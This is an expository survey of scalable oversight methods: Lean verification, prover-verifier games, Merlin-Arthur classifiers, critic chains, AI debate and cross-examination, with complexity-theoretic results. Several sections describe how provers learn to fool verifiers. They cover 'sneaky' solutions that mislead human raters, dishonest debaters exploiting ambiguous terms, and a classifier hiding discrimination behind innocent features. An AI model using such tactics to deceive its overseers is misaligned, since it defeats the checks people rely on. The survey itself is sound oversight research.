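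On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs, and presented them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. If a manuscript has a complete Lean proof, anyone who trusts Lean's kernel can use it to check the proof and accept that the formal statement follows, without reading the proof.

Someone still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. Suppose a company wants to prove that it never loses money, and its programmer states in Lean that revenue minus costs is always at least zero. If both amounts are natural numbers, Lean accepts a very short proof, because subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The proof is correct, but the theorem would hold even if the company lost money.

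A theorem can also assume conditions that no object satisfies, so that it applies to nothing, or use a definition narrower than the one mathematicians use. An author can even add the desired conclusion as an axiom, but this is easy to catch because Lean can list the axioms behind a proof. Comparing a definition with its usual meaning takes someone who knows the subject.

This still saves a lot of work when a theorem takes thousands of lines to prove and twenty to state, using definitions that mathematicians have already examined. A manuscript that introduces its own definitions takes longer to check, and surprising claims deserve the most care. For example, *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) cites a preprint credited to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and kept in a repository for formal mathematics. According to its title, the preprint gives an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in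 2<sup>*o*(*n*)</sup> time. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions on at most three variables each, and most theorists have assumed that no algorithm is that fast. The citation isn't evidence that the claim is right. A reader who had a formal proof would first want to know how it defines an algorithm and counts its steps.

The OpenAI manuscripts that lack Lean proofs are ordinary written justifications. The Next Web (2026), in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, reports OpenAI's warning that these results could contain errors. They remain unverified claims until mathematicians have worked through them. The formal proofs elsewhere in the release provide only a track record, which may not carry over to these manuscripts, because the results that are hardest to formalise may also be the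 most likely to contain mistakes.

### Prover-verifier games

Most tasks have no equivalent of the Lean kernel. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, asked whether a verifier could learn what to check by playing against a prover. Both players are neural networks. The prover sees an input *x* and sends a message *z*, and the verifier then gives a probability *p* for each answer. If *y* is the true answer and 1 means "yes", the players try to minimise

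$$L_{\text{verifier}}=\mathbb E[-\log p(y\mid x,z)],\qquad L_{\text{prover}}=\mathbb E[-\log p(1\mid x,z)].$$

The verifier succeeds when it judges a claim correctly, but the prover succeeds whenever the verifier accepts the claim, even if it is false. The prover therefore helps the verifier on true claims and tries to mislead it on false ones.

Whether the result is a sound protocol depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the verifier already knows the question, it can adopt the rule "always give this answer" and ignore the proof. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that reveal nothing. Informative messages would let the verifier reject false claims with near certainty, giving the prover an enormous logarithmic loss, whereas its loss is only about 0.69 if the verifier is left guessing at 50%.

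The game works as intended if the verifier commits first and the questions come afterwards. Anil and colleagues prove that the equilibria of this version are exactly the complete and sound protocols, provided the verifier can represent a perfect one. If both players commit at the same time, the sound protocols are still equilibria, but so is the outcome where the verifier ignores the prover, because neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

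In one experiment, each image was a 10 × 10 grid containing a red or blue plus sign, and the verifier had to say whether the plus was the target colour. It could see only part of the image, so it relied on the prover to tell it where to look. After training, the researchers froze the verifier and optimised the prover's messages directly to fool it. The verifier still recognised every true case, and 99% of its "yes" answers were right. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover also recognised every true case, but under attack none of its "yes" answers were right.

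Freezing the verifier was necessary because high accuracy during training can come from a giveaway in the prover's style. The test still covers only the attacks the optimiser finds.

In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) showed that equilibria no longer always match sound protocols under looser conditions. They constructed a problem that has a valid protocol that never rejects a true claim, but where an equilibrium of the game can be invalid and a valid protocol can fail to be an equilibrium. Part of the difficulty is that an average loss hides rare failures. A verifier that is always wrong on one input in a million can have a very low average loss, but it is not sound.

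Hammond and Adam-Day propose their own protocols, in which the verifier can ask questions over several rounds, and consider training the verifier on its worst error instead of its average error. With ideal players, these protocols can certify the same classes of problems as the classical one-prover and two-prover systems, and versions with extra verifiers are zero-knowledge. They tested the protocols on small graph problems and on checking code with language models. But the verifier's worst error on a finite training set can be much smaller than its worst error overall.

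### Training solutions that people can follow

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the game to language models and human readers in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first rewarded a model only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate.

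The researchers then set up a game with a much smaller verifier. One model played both a "helpful" prover, which should write correct solutions, and a "sneaky" prover, which should write wrong ones that look right. In each round they trained a new verifier on right and wrong solutions from earlier rounds, then trained the prover against it. Let *V*′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. The reward was

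$$R=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the solution fits the role},\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it does not},\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0.\end{cases}$$

The helpful prover's role is to give correct solutions, and the sneaky prover's is to give wrong ones. If a convincing but wrong solution has *V*′ = 0.5, the sneaky prover gains 0.5 and the helpful prover loses 0.5.

Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more reliably. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and were correct much more often. The prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*.

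The verifiers also became harder to fool. In every round after the initial one, three kinds of attack failed against a verifier one hundredth of the prover's size, measured by training compute. Two of the attacks kept succeeding until round 4 against a verifier one thousandth of the prover's size. Training became unstable with a verifier one ten-thousandth of the prover's size. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could easily predict its mistakes.

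The sneaky prover improved too. Its later solutions contained subtler flaws, and contractors caught fewer of them, although this finding comes from a pilot study whose design problems the researchers acknowledge. The process that makes honest solutions clearer can therefore also make a model better at misleading people. The experiment also provides little evidence about soundness against human readers, because the sneaky prover was trained to fool a small model. A prover trained to fool people might find quite different weaknesses.

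Kirchner and colleagues prove that the verifier-first version of their game has an equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness hold. The theorem assumes that the prover can be any fixed function from problems to solutions, which is not true of any language model. The reward used in practice also departs from the theorem's conditions by giving every unconvincing solution −1, because training went worse with a reward closer to the theory.

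A successor, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), tries to avoid the legibility tax by separating solving from explaining. It keeps an already trained solver unchanged and trains a second model, the translator, to turn the solver's output into a checkable proof with the same answer. The translator cannot improve its score by changing a wrong answer, and its job is to make right ones easy to verify. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested a similar split, partly because pressure on a model's working notes could teach it to hide its intentions.

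Legibility training needs known answers to label solutions as right or wrong. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that the habit of writing readable solutions would carry over to subjects without known answers, but they trained on only one set of fairly easy problems and did not test this.

### Merlin, Morgana and the informative feature

A reader usually can't test an explanation that only highlights part of an image or text. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) adds a test in which two provers select features for a classifier called Arthur. Merlin selects features that should lead Arthur to the right class, while Morgana tries to lead him to the wrong one. Arthur doesn't know which prover sent a feature, and he may answer "Don't know!"

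Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur can cheat. Suppose sea and sky appear equally often in pictures of boats and pictures of islands. Merlin could show a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island, and Arthur would classify perfectly from patches that contain no information about the original pictures. Morgana breaks this code by showing Arthur the sky in a boat picture. Arthur then learns to answer "Don't know!" to sea and sky, and Merlin has to show him parts of the boat instead.

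The researchers measure how informative Merlin's features are by their *precision*, the probability that another image containing the same feature belongs to the same class. Let ε<sub>*c*</sub> bound how often Merlin fails in either class, and let ε<sub>*s*</sub> bound how often Morgana fools Arthur in either class. The average precision is then at least

$$1-\varepsilon_c-\frac{(\kappa/\alpha)\,\varepsilon_s}{1-\varepsilon_c+(\kappa/\alpha)\,\varepsilon_s/B}.$$

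*B* is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller, and α compares Morgana's success at finding Merlin's features in the other class with Merlin's own success. The remaining quantity, κ, describes how unevenly features cluster. For example, suppose class A has six images that each show a different fish and one image with six different fruits, while class B has six images with one of those fruits each and one image with all six fish. Each fish appears once in each class, so it doesn't indicate the class, yet the rule "fish means A, fruit means B" works on 12 of the 14 images. Morgana can exploit only the two crowded images, and κ is 6.

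With equal classes, a 5% failure rate for Merlin and a 2% success rate for Morgana, the bound guarantees a precision of at least 93% if κ/α is 1. This means the feature provides at least 0.63 bits of information about the class, out of a possible 1. If κ/α is 6, the guarantee drops to 84%, or 0.36 bits. At 50 it is 44%, which is useless because an uninformative feature has a precision of 50%. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that real datasets have a small κ, which they can't currently confirm, and conjecture that Merlin would struggle to find the troublesome features anyway. On pairs of handwritten digits, the measured precision always exceeded the bound calculated under this assumption, but the bound became loose when Merlin could show only a few pixels.

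In one test, they used census records to train the system to hire only men, while penalising Merlin for revealing sex as the reason. Without a soundness requirement, Merlin sent "education" for men and "working hours" for women, so the system discriminated behind innocent-looking explanations. When they required at least 90% soundness, Merlin went back to showing sex. A larger penalty made him hide it again, but accuracy then fell to 45%, close to chance, and the discrimination stopped.

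An auditor could use the same approach by supplying their own Morgana, which would have to be about as capable as the company's Merlin. The bound certifies that a feature is informative, but not that using it is fair. The researchers had removed marital status and relationship from these records because Merlin could use them to signal sex.

### Critics of critics

Prose proofs can contain mathematics that is too hard for a small verifier and that nobody has formalised. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Shao and colleagues used in 2025 for large-scale training in mathematical reasoning. One model criticises a proof, and another criticises the criticism.

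A critic rewarded for rejecting bad proofs can earn that reward while citing an error that isn't there, so a second critic is useful for checking the first. Specific criticisms are often easy to check. If a critic writes that line 14 divides by zero when *n* = 1, another model can substitute 1 and see whether it does. There is no such quick check for the report "I found no error", so adding critics helps more against invented errors than against missed ones. The last critic is also a trained model, and no theorem guarantees its verdict.

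### Where a learned verifier loses the guarantee

Classical soundness must hold for every input and every prover, but training covers only some of them. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) analyzes what is needed to learn a sound verifier from correct proofs alone. Suppose the right verifier is one of a finite set *H* of candidates. The learner can discard every candidate that rejects a training proof, then accept a new proof only if all the remaining candidates accept it. The right verifier is never discarded, so the learner never accepts a proof that the right verifier would reject.

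The cost is that it also rejects some correct proofs. With *m* training proofs and probability at least 1 − δ, it does so at a rate of order

$$\frac{|H|+\log(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

The number of training proofs therefore has to grow in proportion to the number of candidates. This is manageable for a thousand candidates, but a neural network has vastly more possible settings than any collection has proofs, so the bound is not useful for neural networks. A network trained in the usual way also doesn't follow this cautious rule.

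The available measurements of language models as proof checkers are averages over fixed collections of proofs. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged 91% of its own proofs and 89% of those by OpenAI's o3, while o3 correctly judged 81% of its own and 92% of Gemini's. Newer models may do better than these two, which date from 2025. But even 99% accuracy on a fixed collection wouldn't show how a checker performs against a prover that searches for proofs the checker misjudges.

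Repeating the check doesn't help as it does in sum-check, where each repetition uses new random challenges. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) asked two open models for up to seven verdicts on the same proof and found that unanimity declined only slowly as the number of verdicts grew. This consistency makes a grader more dependable in one sense, but a proof that exploits a consistent weakness in the grader can pass all seven times.

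*Verify to Amplify* (2026) proves that a learned verifier can still make the whole system reliable when the provers, the models that propose solution steps, adapt to its earlier verdicts. The result requires that, after any correct partial solution, at least one prover has a reasonable chance of proposing a correct next step. It also requires a trusted source of correct verdicts during training. Lean can sometimes be that source for proofs, but for a contract it would have to be the lawyer, and the verifier would learn the lawyer's mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that most research on checking model outputs either uses verification as a training tool or assumes that the checker is correct.

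## Two competing explainers and cross-examination

A trained verifier can miss the same kind of flaw every time it reads a proof. In a debate, a second prover looks for the flaws and wins by finding one. Irving and colleagues propose training AI systems with a zero-sum game in which two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. After training, users can take the opening answer without running a debate, since a system trained against strong opponents should have learned to open with an answer it can defend.

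### Adding a rebuttal, then a rebuttal of the rebuttal

A single written justification can prove claims of the form

$$\exists x\;\; H(q,x)=1,$$

where *H* is the judge's check. This covers "forty exams fit into ten slots" but not, in general, "ten slots are the fewest possible". A debate with two turns covers both. Alice shows a ten-slot timetable *x*, Bob answers with a nine-slot timetable *y*, and the judge sides with Alice if hers works and his doesn't. Her claim is true exactly when

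$$\exists x\,\forall y\;\; H(q,x,y)=1.$$

The judge only checks the two timetables and never has to search for a nine-slot one, because Bob will supply one if it exists. Claims of this form make up the class Σ₂ᵖ.

Two turns are too few if Bob's reply has a flaw that the judge can't see. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after the second statement would choose Bali, and one who stopped after the third would choose Alaska. Each extra turn adds a quantifier:

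$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\;\; H(q,x_0,x_1,\ldots,x_{n-1})=1.$$

A fixed number of turns *n* gives the *n*th level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class is PSPACE.

Debates can be short because they follow a single line of argument. If every statement had ten possible replies, there would be 10<sup>20</sup> possible debates of twenty statements, but the judge reads only one. That debate is informative if both debaters always choose the reply that most damages the other's case. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur Go player who can't evaluate two professionals' moves but can see who won the game.

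A debater wins by refuting a single point, even if the opponent's other points are sound, which keeps the debate to one line of argument. This rule suits arguments in which every step is necessary but works poorly for those that combine many weak pieces of evidence. Irving and colleagues therefore suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak one only if the debater has overstated its strength.

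### Halving the disagreement

A debate can settle a question about a huge number of cases with a single test. For example, the range from 1 to 16 contains six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob names a half where her count is wrong. They repeat this on that half until only one number is left to test.

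| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Half that Bob names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 for 15, 0 for 16 | 15 |

The judge tests 15, finds that it equals 3 × 5, and declares Bob the winner. The judge needed only four additions and one primality test. Alice could not have avoided losing, because true counts for the two halves add up to the true total, so a false total always requires a false count for at least one half. If she had said six, she could have given true counts throughout and won whichever halves Bob named.

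For the roughly 10<sup>30</sup> numbers up to 2<sup>100</sup>, the same debate takes 100 splits and still ends with one test. The debaters have much more to do, because the best known way to count the primes up to 2<sup>*n*</sup>, according to Irving and colleagues, takes roughly 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> steps, or about 10<sup>15</sup> for *n* = 100.

The same method works for any calculation that uses limited memory, which is why debate reaches all of PSPACE. If a machine's complete state fits into 1,000 bits, it can pass through at most 2<sup>1000</sup> states before it repeats one and loops. Alice claims that the machine will answer "yes" and writes down its state at the halfway point, as the prover does in Chang and colleagues' protocol. Bob then chooses which half to check, whereas their protocol uses a coin toss. After about 1,000 halvings, Alice and Bob disagree about a single step, which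 the judge checks. Alice has then written about a million bits about a run of up to 10<sup>301</sup> steps.

Debate can't decide problems outside PSPACE, and neither can questioning a single prover, because a machine with polynomial memory can try every exchange in turn.

The halving argument relativises, because if the disputed step is a question for a lawyer, the judge can ask the lawyer. Debate can therefore settle whether a lawyer would approve an odd number of 1,048,576 clauses, which no single prover could certify. Alice says whether the number of approved clauses in each half is odd or even, and if her overall answer is wrong, her answer for one of the halves is wrong too. After twenty halvings, one clause remains, and the judge shows it to the lawyer.

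### Older work on competing provers

Theorists developed most of this mathematics long before anyone applied it to AI oversight. In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved that the problems solvable in polynomial time by machines that alternate between "there is" and "for every" choices are exactly those in PSPACE. In Irving and colleagues' theorem, each of two players makes one kind of choice.

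Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz introduced a version in which a referee exchanges private messages with each prover. According to *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014), Feige and Kilian later proved that a single round of private messages is enough for PSPACE and that polynomially many rounds reach EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE and lies inside NEXP. Privacy therefore appears to add power, since an open debate stops at PSPACE. But *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* points out that Feige and Kilian's proof for EXP uses arithmetisation. The proof therefore meets the same obstacle as sum-check when the standard is human judgement.

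Canetti, Riva and Rothblum proposed delegating a calculation to two competing cloud companies. The customer gets the right answer as long as at least one company is reliable, without knowing which. Kol and Raz arrived at the same idea independently and showed that competition reduces communication. For a circuit with *S* gates and depth *d*, their protocol needs *r* rounds and about *d*<sup>1/*r*</sup> bits, times a power of log *S*. The single-prover protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum has *d* in place of *d*<sup>1/*r*</sup>. With three rounds and a circuit a million layers deep, that factor is 100 instead of a million. Kol and Raz's protocol is also algebraic, so it is meant for calculations that someone can write out in full.

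### What the theorem assumes about the debaters

The PSPACE theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. In the prime debate, Alice's count of four for the half 1–8 was true, so if Bob had named that half, she could have told the truth from then on and won with a false total. An honest Alice wins however Bob plays, but she loses with a false claim only if he plays well. Sum-check doesn't depend on an opponent in this way, because its soundness comes from the verifier's own coin tosses.

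*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) makes the same distinction in its definitions. A training method "accesses" a class if a human judge limited to polynomial time can judge so that a model playing optimally answers every problem in the class correctly. Someone who knows that the model is optimal can then trust its answers, even if they can't verify them. If the judge may count only what they can verify themselves, debate reaches only NP.

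A comment on that post goes further. It argues that if nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, and if PSPACE contains such problems, then no real machine can play these debates perfectly, and proofs about perfect play don't show that a trained system is safe. Another commenter replied that results about the ideal case are still worth having, just as people have more confidence in a learning algorithm that provably finds the best policy when given unlimited data. That seems right, but even a small error rate can make a debater fail often. If Alice hides her lie in a single number, Bob will lose it if he names the wrong half even once. A Bob who names the correct half 99% of the time will get through all 100 splits without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

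Whether debate works with human judges depends on a claim that Irving and colleagues put as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. The theorem can't settle it, because its judge is an algorithm that always checks correctly, whereas a person can find a false statement more convincing than its refutation. If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters will do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can, that training will lead them to do so, and that the resulting systems will be about as capable as any others.

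Some questions will be too hard for any debate of reasonable length. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits this, provided the debater can defend the admission. In a debate about who wins a certain game, with a limit of 100 moves, Alice could say that 100 moves are too few to decide it. Bob would then try to beat her within the limit, and if she held out, she would have shown that the game can't be decided in time. It is harder to deal with a debater who claims to know something it doesn't, because if its opponent can't show that it is bluffing, the judge may never find out.

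### A test with handwritten digits

In 2018 language models were too weak to hold a real debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network to act as judge. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when given six bright pixels chosen at random, and 48.2% of the time when given four.

In the debate, both players saw the whole image. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing a bright pixel to the judge. They could choose which pixel to show but couldn't fake its value. In one version, the liar had to commit to a particular wrong digit at the start. In the other, it won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

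| Pixels | Random pixels | Debate, no commitment | Debate, liar commits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The middle column is the fairer comparison with random pixels, because the judge chooses among all ten digits in both cases. The gain there is 15 points with six pixels and 11.5 with four. People usually quote the last column, where the judge's task is easier because it chooses between only two digits. The committed liar did have one advantage, since the researchers tried all nine wrong digits on each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them succeeded.

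The players chose their moves with a search that simulated 10,000 continuations per move and could consult the judge directly, so they played nearly as well as the theory assumes. The liar succeeded mostly by claiming that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the rules let players reveal only bright pixels, so an honest player couldn't refute "8" by showing a dark spot where an 8 has a stroke.

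The experiment shows that, with one fixed judge and evidence that nobody can forge, competition can select better evidence than chance does. It is a weak guide to arguments in words, where a debater can also lie about the evidence.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could try a version of debate in ordinary language. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, describe it to a judge who can't see it, and may each reveal one pixel. Alice might say that the middle of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Eventually Bob has to say something false about the colour of a particular spot, and Alice reveals the pixel there. In informal games, the researchers found lying extremely hard, but they left a proper experiment for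 later.

### Questioning copies of a debater

The liar in the digit game did much worse once it had committed to one lie. Holding someone to what they said is harder in ordinary language. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates they ran at OpenAI in late 2019 on physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when an ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and kept returning to their most persuasive points. Even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate couldn't reliably find the right answer.

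The researchers then made debaters narrow the argument to one disputed claim at a time, as in the halving debate. This exposed a problem with ambiguous words. There are four primes up to 10, but suppose Alice says there are five, with three between 1 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If Bob attacks the first count, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he attacks the second, she lists 5 and 7. Each answer is fine by itself, but she has counted 5 twice.

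Here Bob could ask what "between" means. But a long argument may depend on more ambiguous terms than anyone can define in the space available. An honest debater will use some of them too, so the judge can't just penalise ambiguity. In one of the physics debates, "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice with the air inside it, and the dishonest debater used whichever meaning helped defend the part of the argument under attack.

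Cross-examination lets Bob put his question to a copy of Alice from just after she made the claim. The copy doesn't know which part Bob will attack, so it can't pick the convenient meaning. If it says the second range starts after 5, Bob attacks the count of two. If it says both ranges include 5, he attacks the addition. If several copies disagree, he shows the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, and the judge reads only the answers a debater quotes.

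Copying an AI system means saving its state and running it again. For people, Barnes and colleagues propose teams of two. One partner leaves the room and later answers the same question after seeing only the debate and notes up to the relevant point. The other team wins if it can tell the two partners' answers apart.

### Committing to something too large to write down

Cross-examination also lets debate settle more questions in theory. In the halving argument, Alice has to write down the machine's state at the midpoint, which she can't do if the state is longer than anything the judge could read. She can only describe it vaguely, and after a few halvings a vast number of states may fit her descriptions, so Bob can't tell which half contains the false step. If he can question copies of her, he can ask for any single bit of any state, and a consistent Alice has in effect committed to every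 bit.

The map with 2<sup>100</sup> regions, where a short program says which regions touch, shows how this reaches NEXP. Alice claims that three colours are enough. A full colouring would be far too long to write, so Bob asks one copy of her for the colour of one region and another copy for the colour of a neighbour. Neither copy sees the other's question. There are two possibilities:

- If the copies always give the same colour for the same region, their answers define one complete colouring. When the map can't be coloured with three colours, that colouring has a border with the same colour on both sides, and an unlimited Bob knows where it is. The judge runs the program to confirm that the two regions touch and compares two colours.
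- If the colour of some region varies from copy to copy, Bob asks about that region several times and shows the judge two different answers.

It does no harm if all the copies tell the same lie, because their consistency commits them to one story and Bob only has to find where it fails.

Babai, Fortnow and Lund had already obtained NEXP with a different model, in which the provers cannot communicate. Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson introduced this model, called multi-prover interactive proofs (*MIP*), in 1988. The verifier questions two provers separately, as a detective questions two suspects, though the provers may have agreed on a story beforehand.

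Both methods use separation to force consistent answers, but they find errors differently. An MIP verifier has no opponent to tell it where the bad border is, and if only one border were bad, checking borders at random would practically never find it. Babai, Fortnow and Lund therefore encode the whole colouring as a polynomial, which lets the verifier catch the provers even if both are lying. This method fails with human judgement for the same reason as sum-check. Cross-examination works with real questions throughout, but it needs a Bob who wants to win and can find one bad border among an astronomical number.

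Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination seemed to help in several of their debates, though they give no figures. They worry that using it in training may reward strange behaviour. A dishonest debater wants to give answers that its own copies will repeat but its opponent can't predict, which is nearly impossible if both debaters are copies of the same model. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies, teammates lose unless they make the same move, and neither team can coordinate in secret. They think such a game has no stable outcome, which could make training unstable. They also worry that a debater might force a draw by stalling or by making an argument too long for either side to follow.

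Judges are told to assume that at least one debater is completely honest. A judge can then look for one clear lie instead of weighing two whole cases, and can accept anything both sides agree on. Early in training, though, both debaters may be dishonest, and a judge who reliably rewards only complete honesty gives them little reason to become slightly more honest.

Some later debate protocols leave out both cross-examination and direct counterarguments. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists as an open problem how to bring them back while still handling arguments whose flaw neither side can find.

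### How much the judge has to read

Polynomial time is generous for a human judge, who may not want to read even one long transcript. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, imagine a voter who is too busy to follow a debate between two candidates. If the candidates use a suitable format, the voter can work out with high probability who won by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the debate. This works for every problem in PSPACE, though the fixed number doesn't include what the voter reads of the question itself. The format also relies on the kind of algebraic encoding behind the PCP theorem, which Fortnow showed can fail when there is an oracle.

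In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) also count the bits the judge reads from the question, and they use a judge who tosses no coins. They define the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no function *f*, written DQC(*f*), as the smallest number of bits a judge must read from the input and the transcript together to be sure of the right answer when the honest debater plays well. The debaters have unlimited computing power and the transcript can be as long as they like.

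Their main tool is simple. Alice claims that a circuit outputs 0 and writes down the value of every gate. If the output is really 1, she must either admit it at the last gate or get some gate wrong. The first gate she gets wrong has correct inputs and an incorrect output, so Bob can point to it. The judge reads the gate's number, Alice's value for it and the values of its two inputs. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this cross-examination too, although nobody questions any copies.) It follows that

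$$\mathrm{DQC}(f)\le \log_2(\text{number of gates})+3.$$

For a circuit with 2<sup>20</sup> gates, Alice writes about a million bits. Bob needs 20 bits to name a gate, and the judge reads those and the three bits Alice wrote for that gate's inputs and output, 23 in total. Bob wins if he points to an "and" gate where Alice has written 1 for the output but 1 and 0 for the inputs.

The debaters can also work down through the circuit from the output, as in the prime debate. If Alice says that an "and" gate outputs 0, she has to name an input that is 0. If that input comes from an "or" gate, Bob replies by naming one of that gate's inputs that is 1, and so on until they reach a bit of the original question. The judge reads one bit per layer and one bit of the question. This works about as well as the first method for a circuit with 20 layers, but it is impractical for one with a million.

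A further step covers problems for which no small circuit may exist. In an ordinary PSPACE debate, the judge reads the whole transcript and runs a polynomial-time check on it. Alice can write out that check gate by gate as well, and Bob points to a mistake. If the question has 1,000 bits and the check takes 1,000<sup>3</sup> gates, the judge reads 33 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this describes the limits of the method exactly:

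$$\mathsf{PSPACE/poly}=\{f:\mathrm{DQC}(f)\le O(\log n)\}.$$

The suffix "/poly" means that the machine may use a helper text of polynomial length, which must be the same for all questions of a given length. The reverse inclusion also holds because a judge who reads so few bits could look in only polynomially many places. A polynomial-length debate can therefore include them all, and the judge's instructions fit into the helper text.

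There is also a lower limit on how many bits the judge must read. Some answers, such as whether the question contains an odd number of ones, depend on every bit of the question. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on those already read, can reach at most 2<sup>ℓ</sup> − 1 different positions across all possible debates. If the judge could never read one of the question's *n* bits, changing that bit would change the right answer but not the verdict. The judge therefore needs at least log₂ *n* bits, or 20 for a million-bit question. Allowing random choices and an error rate of one third lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

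Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a question of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. What they prove is slightly weaker. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, at least 20 queries are needed, and the upper bound grows with the size of the calculation, though it is still only 63 for 10<sup>18</sup> gates. The exact number for a given problem will be hard to find, because a proof that some problem in NP needs log₂ *n* + 6 queries, where *n* is the length of the question in bits, would also show that it needs a circuit of at least 8*n* gates. The best lower bound proved so far for an explicit problem is about 5*n* gates.

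### Twenty-three bits and a person's time

The theorem assumes that the judge already knows the whole circuit. A person who hears that gate 700,001 is wrong still has to find out what that gate does and what its inputs stand for. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about a proof of several thousand pages in unfamiliar mathematics. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and Bob says that the lemma follows trivially from Theorem 14.2 and Definition 17.6. The judge understands almost none of this. The debate can continue until it reaches one simple inference, but even that may be about functors, and learning what a functor is takes much longer than reading the sentence.

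The bound also assumes gates with two one-bit inputs. If the disputed step is a lawyer's verdict on a clause, the lawyer has to read the clause, and 2,000 characters of ordinary text take up about 16,000 bits. The judge needs only one such verdict, which takes much less work than having the lawyer read the whole contract, but almost all of that work is thinking about the clause, and very little is reading the 20 bits that say where to look. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the effort human verdicts require among their open questions.

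A human judge can also make mistakes. If the judge misreads each bit with a probability of 1%, there is about a 21% chance of at least one mistake in 23 bits. One wrong digit in the gate's number is enough to send the judge to a gate that Alice got right. Repeating each reading could guard against this with a little extra work. It is harder to guard against the judge misunderstanding what the step means after reading every bit correctly.

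The count also leaves out the debaters' work. A computer can easily write and check a million gate values, but in a debate about a PSPACE problem the honest side may need exponential time to work out which move to make. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether so few queries would be enough if the debaters had realistic limits on computation.

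## Doubly efficient debate

No real system has exponential time to work out its next move, so in a debate about a PSPACE problem an honest debater could lose to a liar by running out of time. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023, published at ICML 2024), Brown-Cohen and colleagues look for debates that the honest side can win with little more work than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

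### The definition

A debate protocol consists of rules for the judge *V* and an honest strategy for each debater: *A* for Alice, who argues for "yes", and *B* for Bob, who argues for "no". It decides a class of questions if there are numbers *c* > ½ > *s* such that, for every question in the class,

$$\text{the answer is yes} \Rightarrow \text{for every } B',\ \Pr[V \text{ sides with } A \text{ against } B'] \ge c,$$

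$$\text{the answer is no} \Rightarrow \text{for every } A',\ \Pr[V \text{ sides with } A' \text{ against } B] \le s.$$

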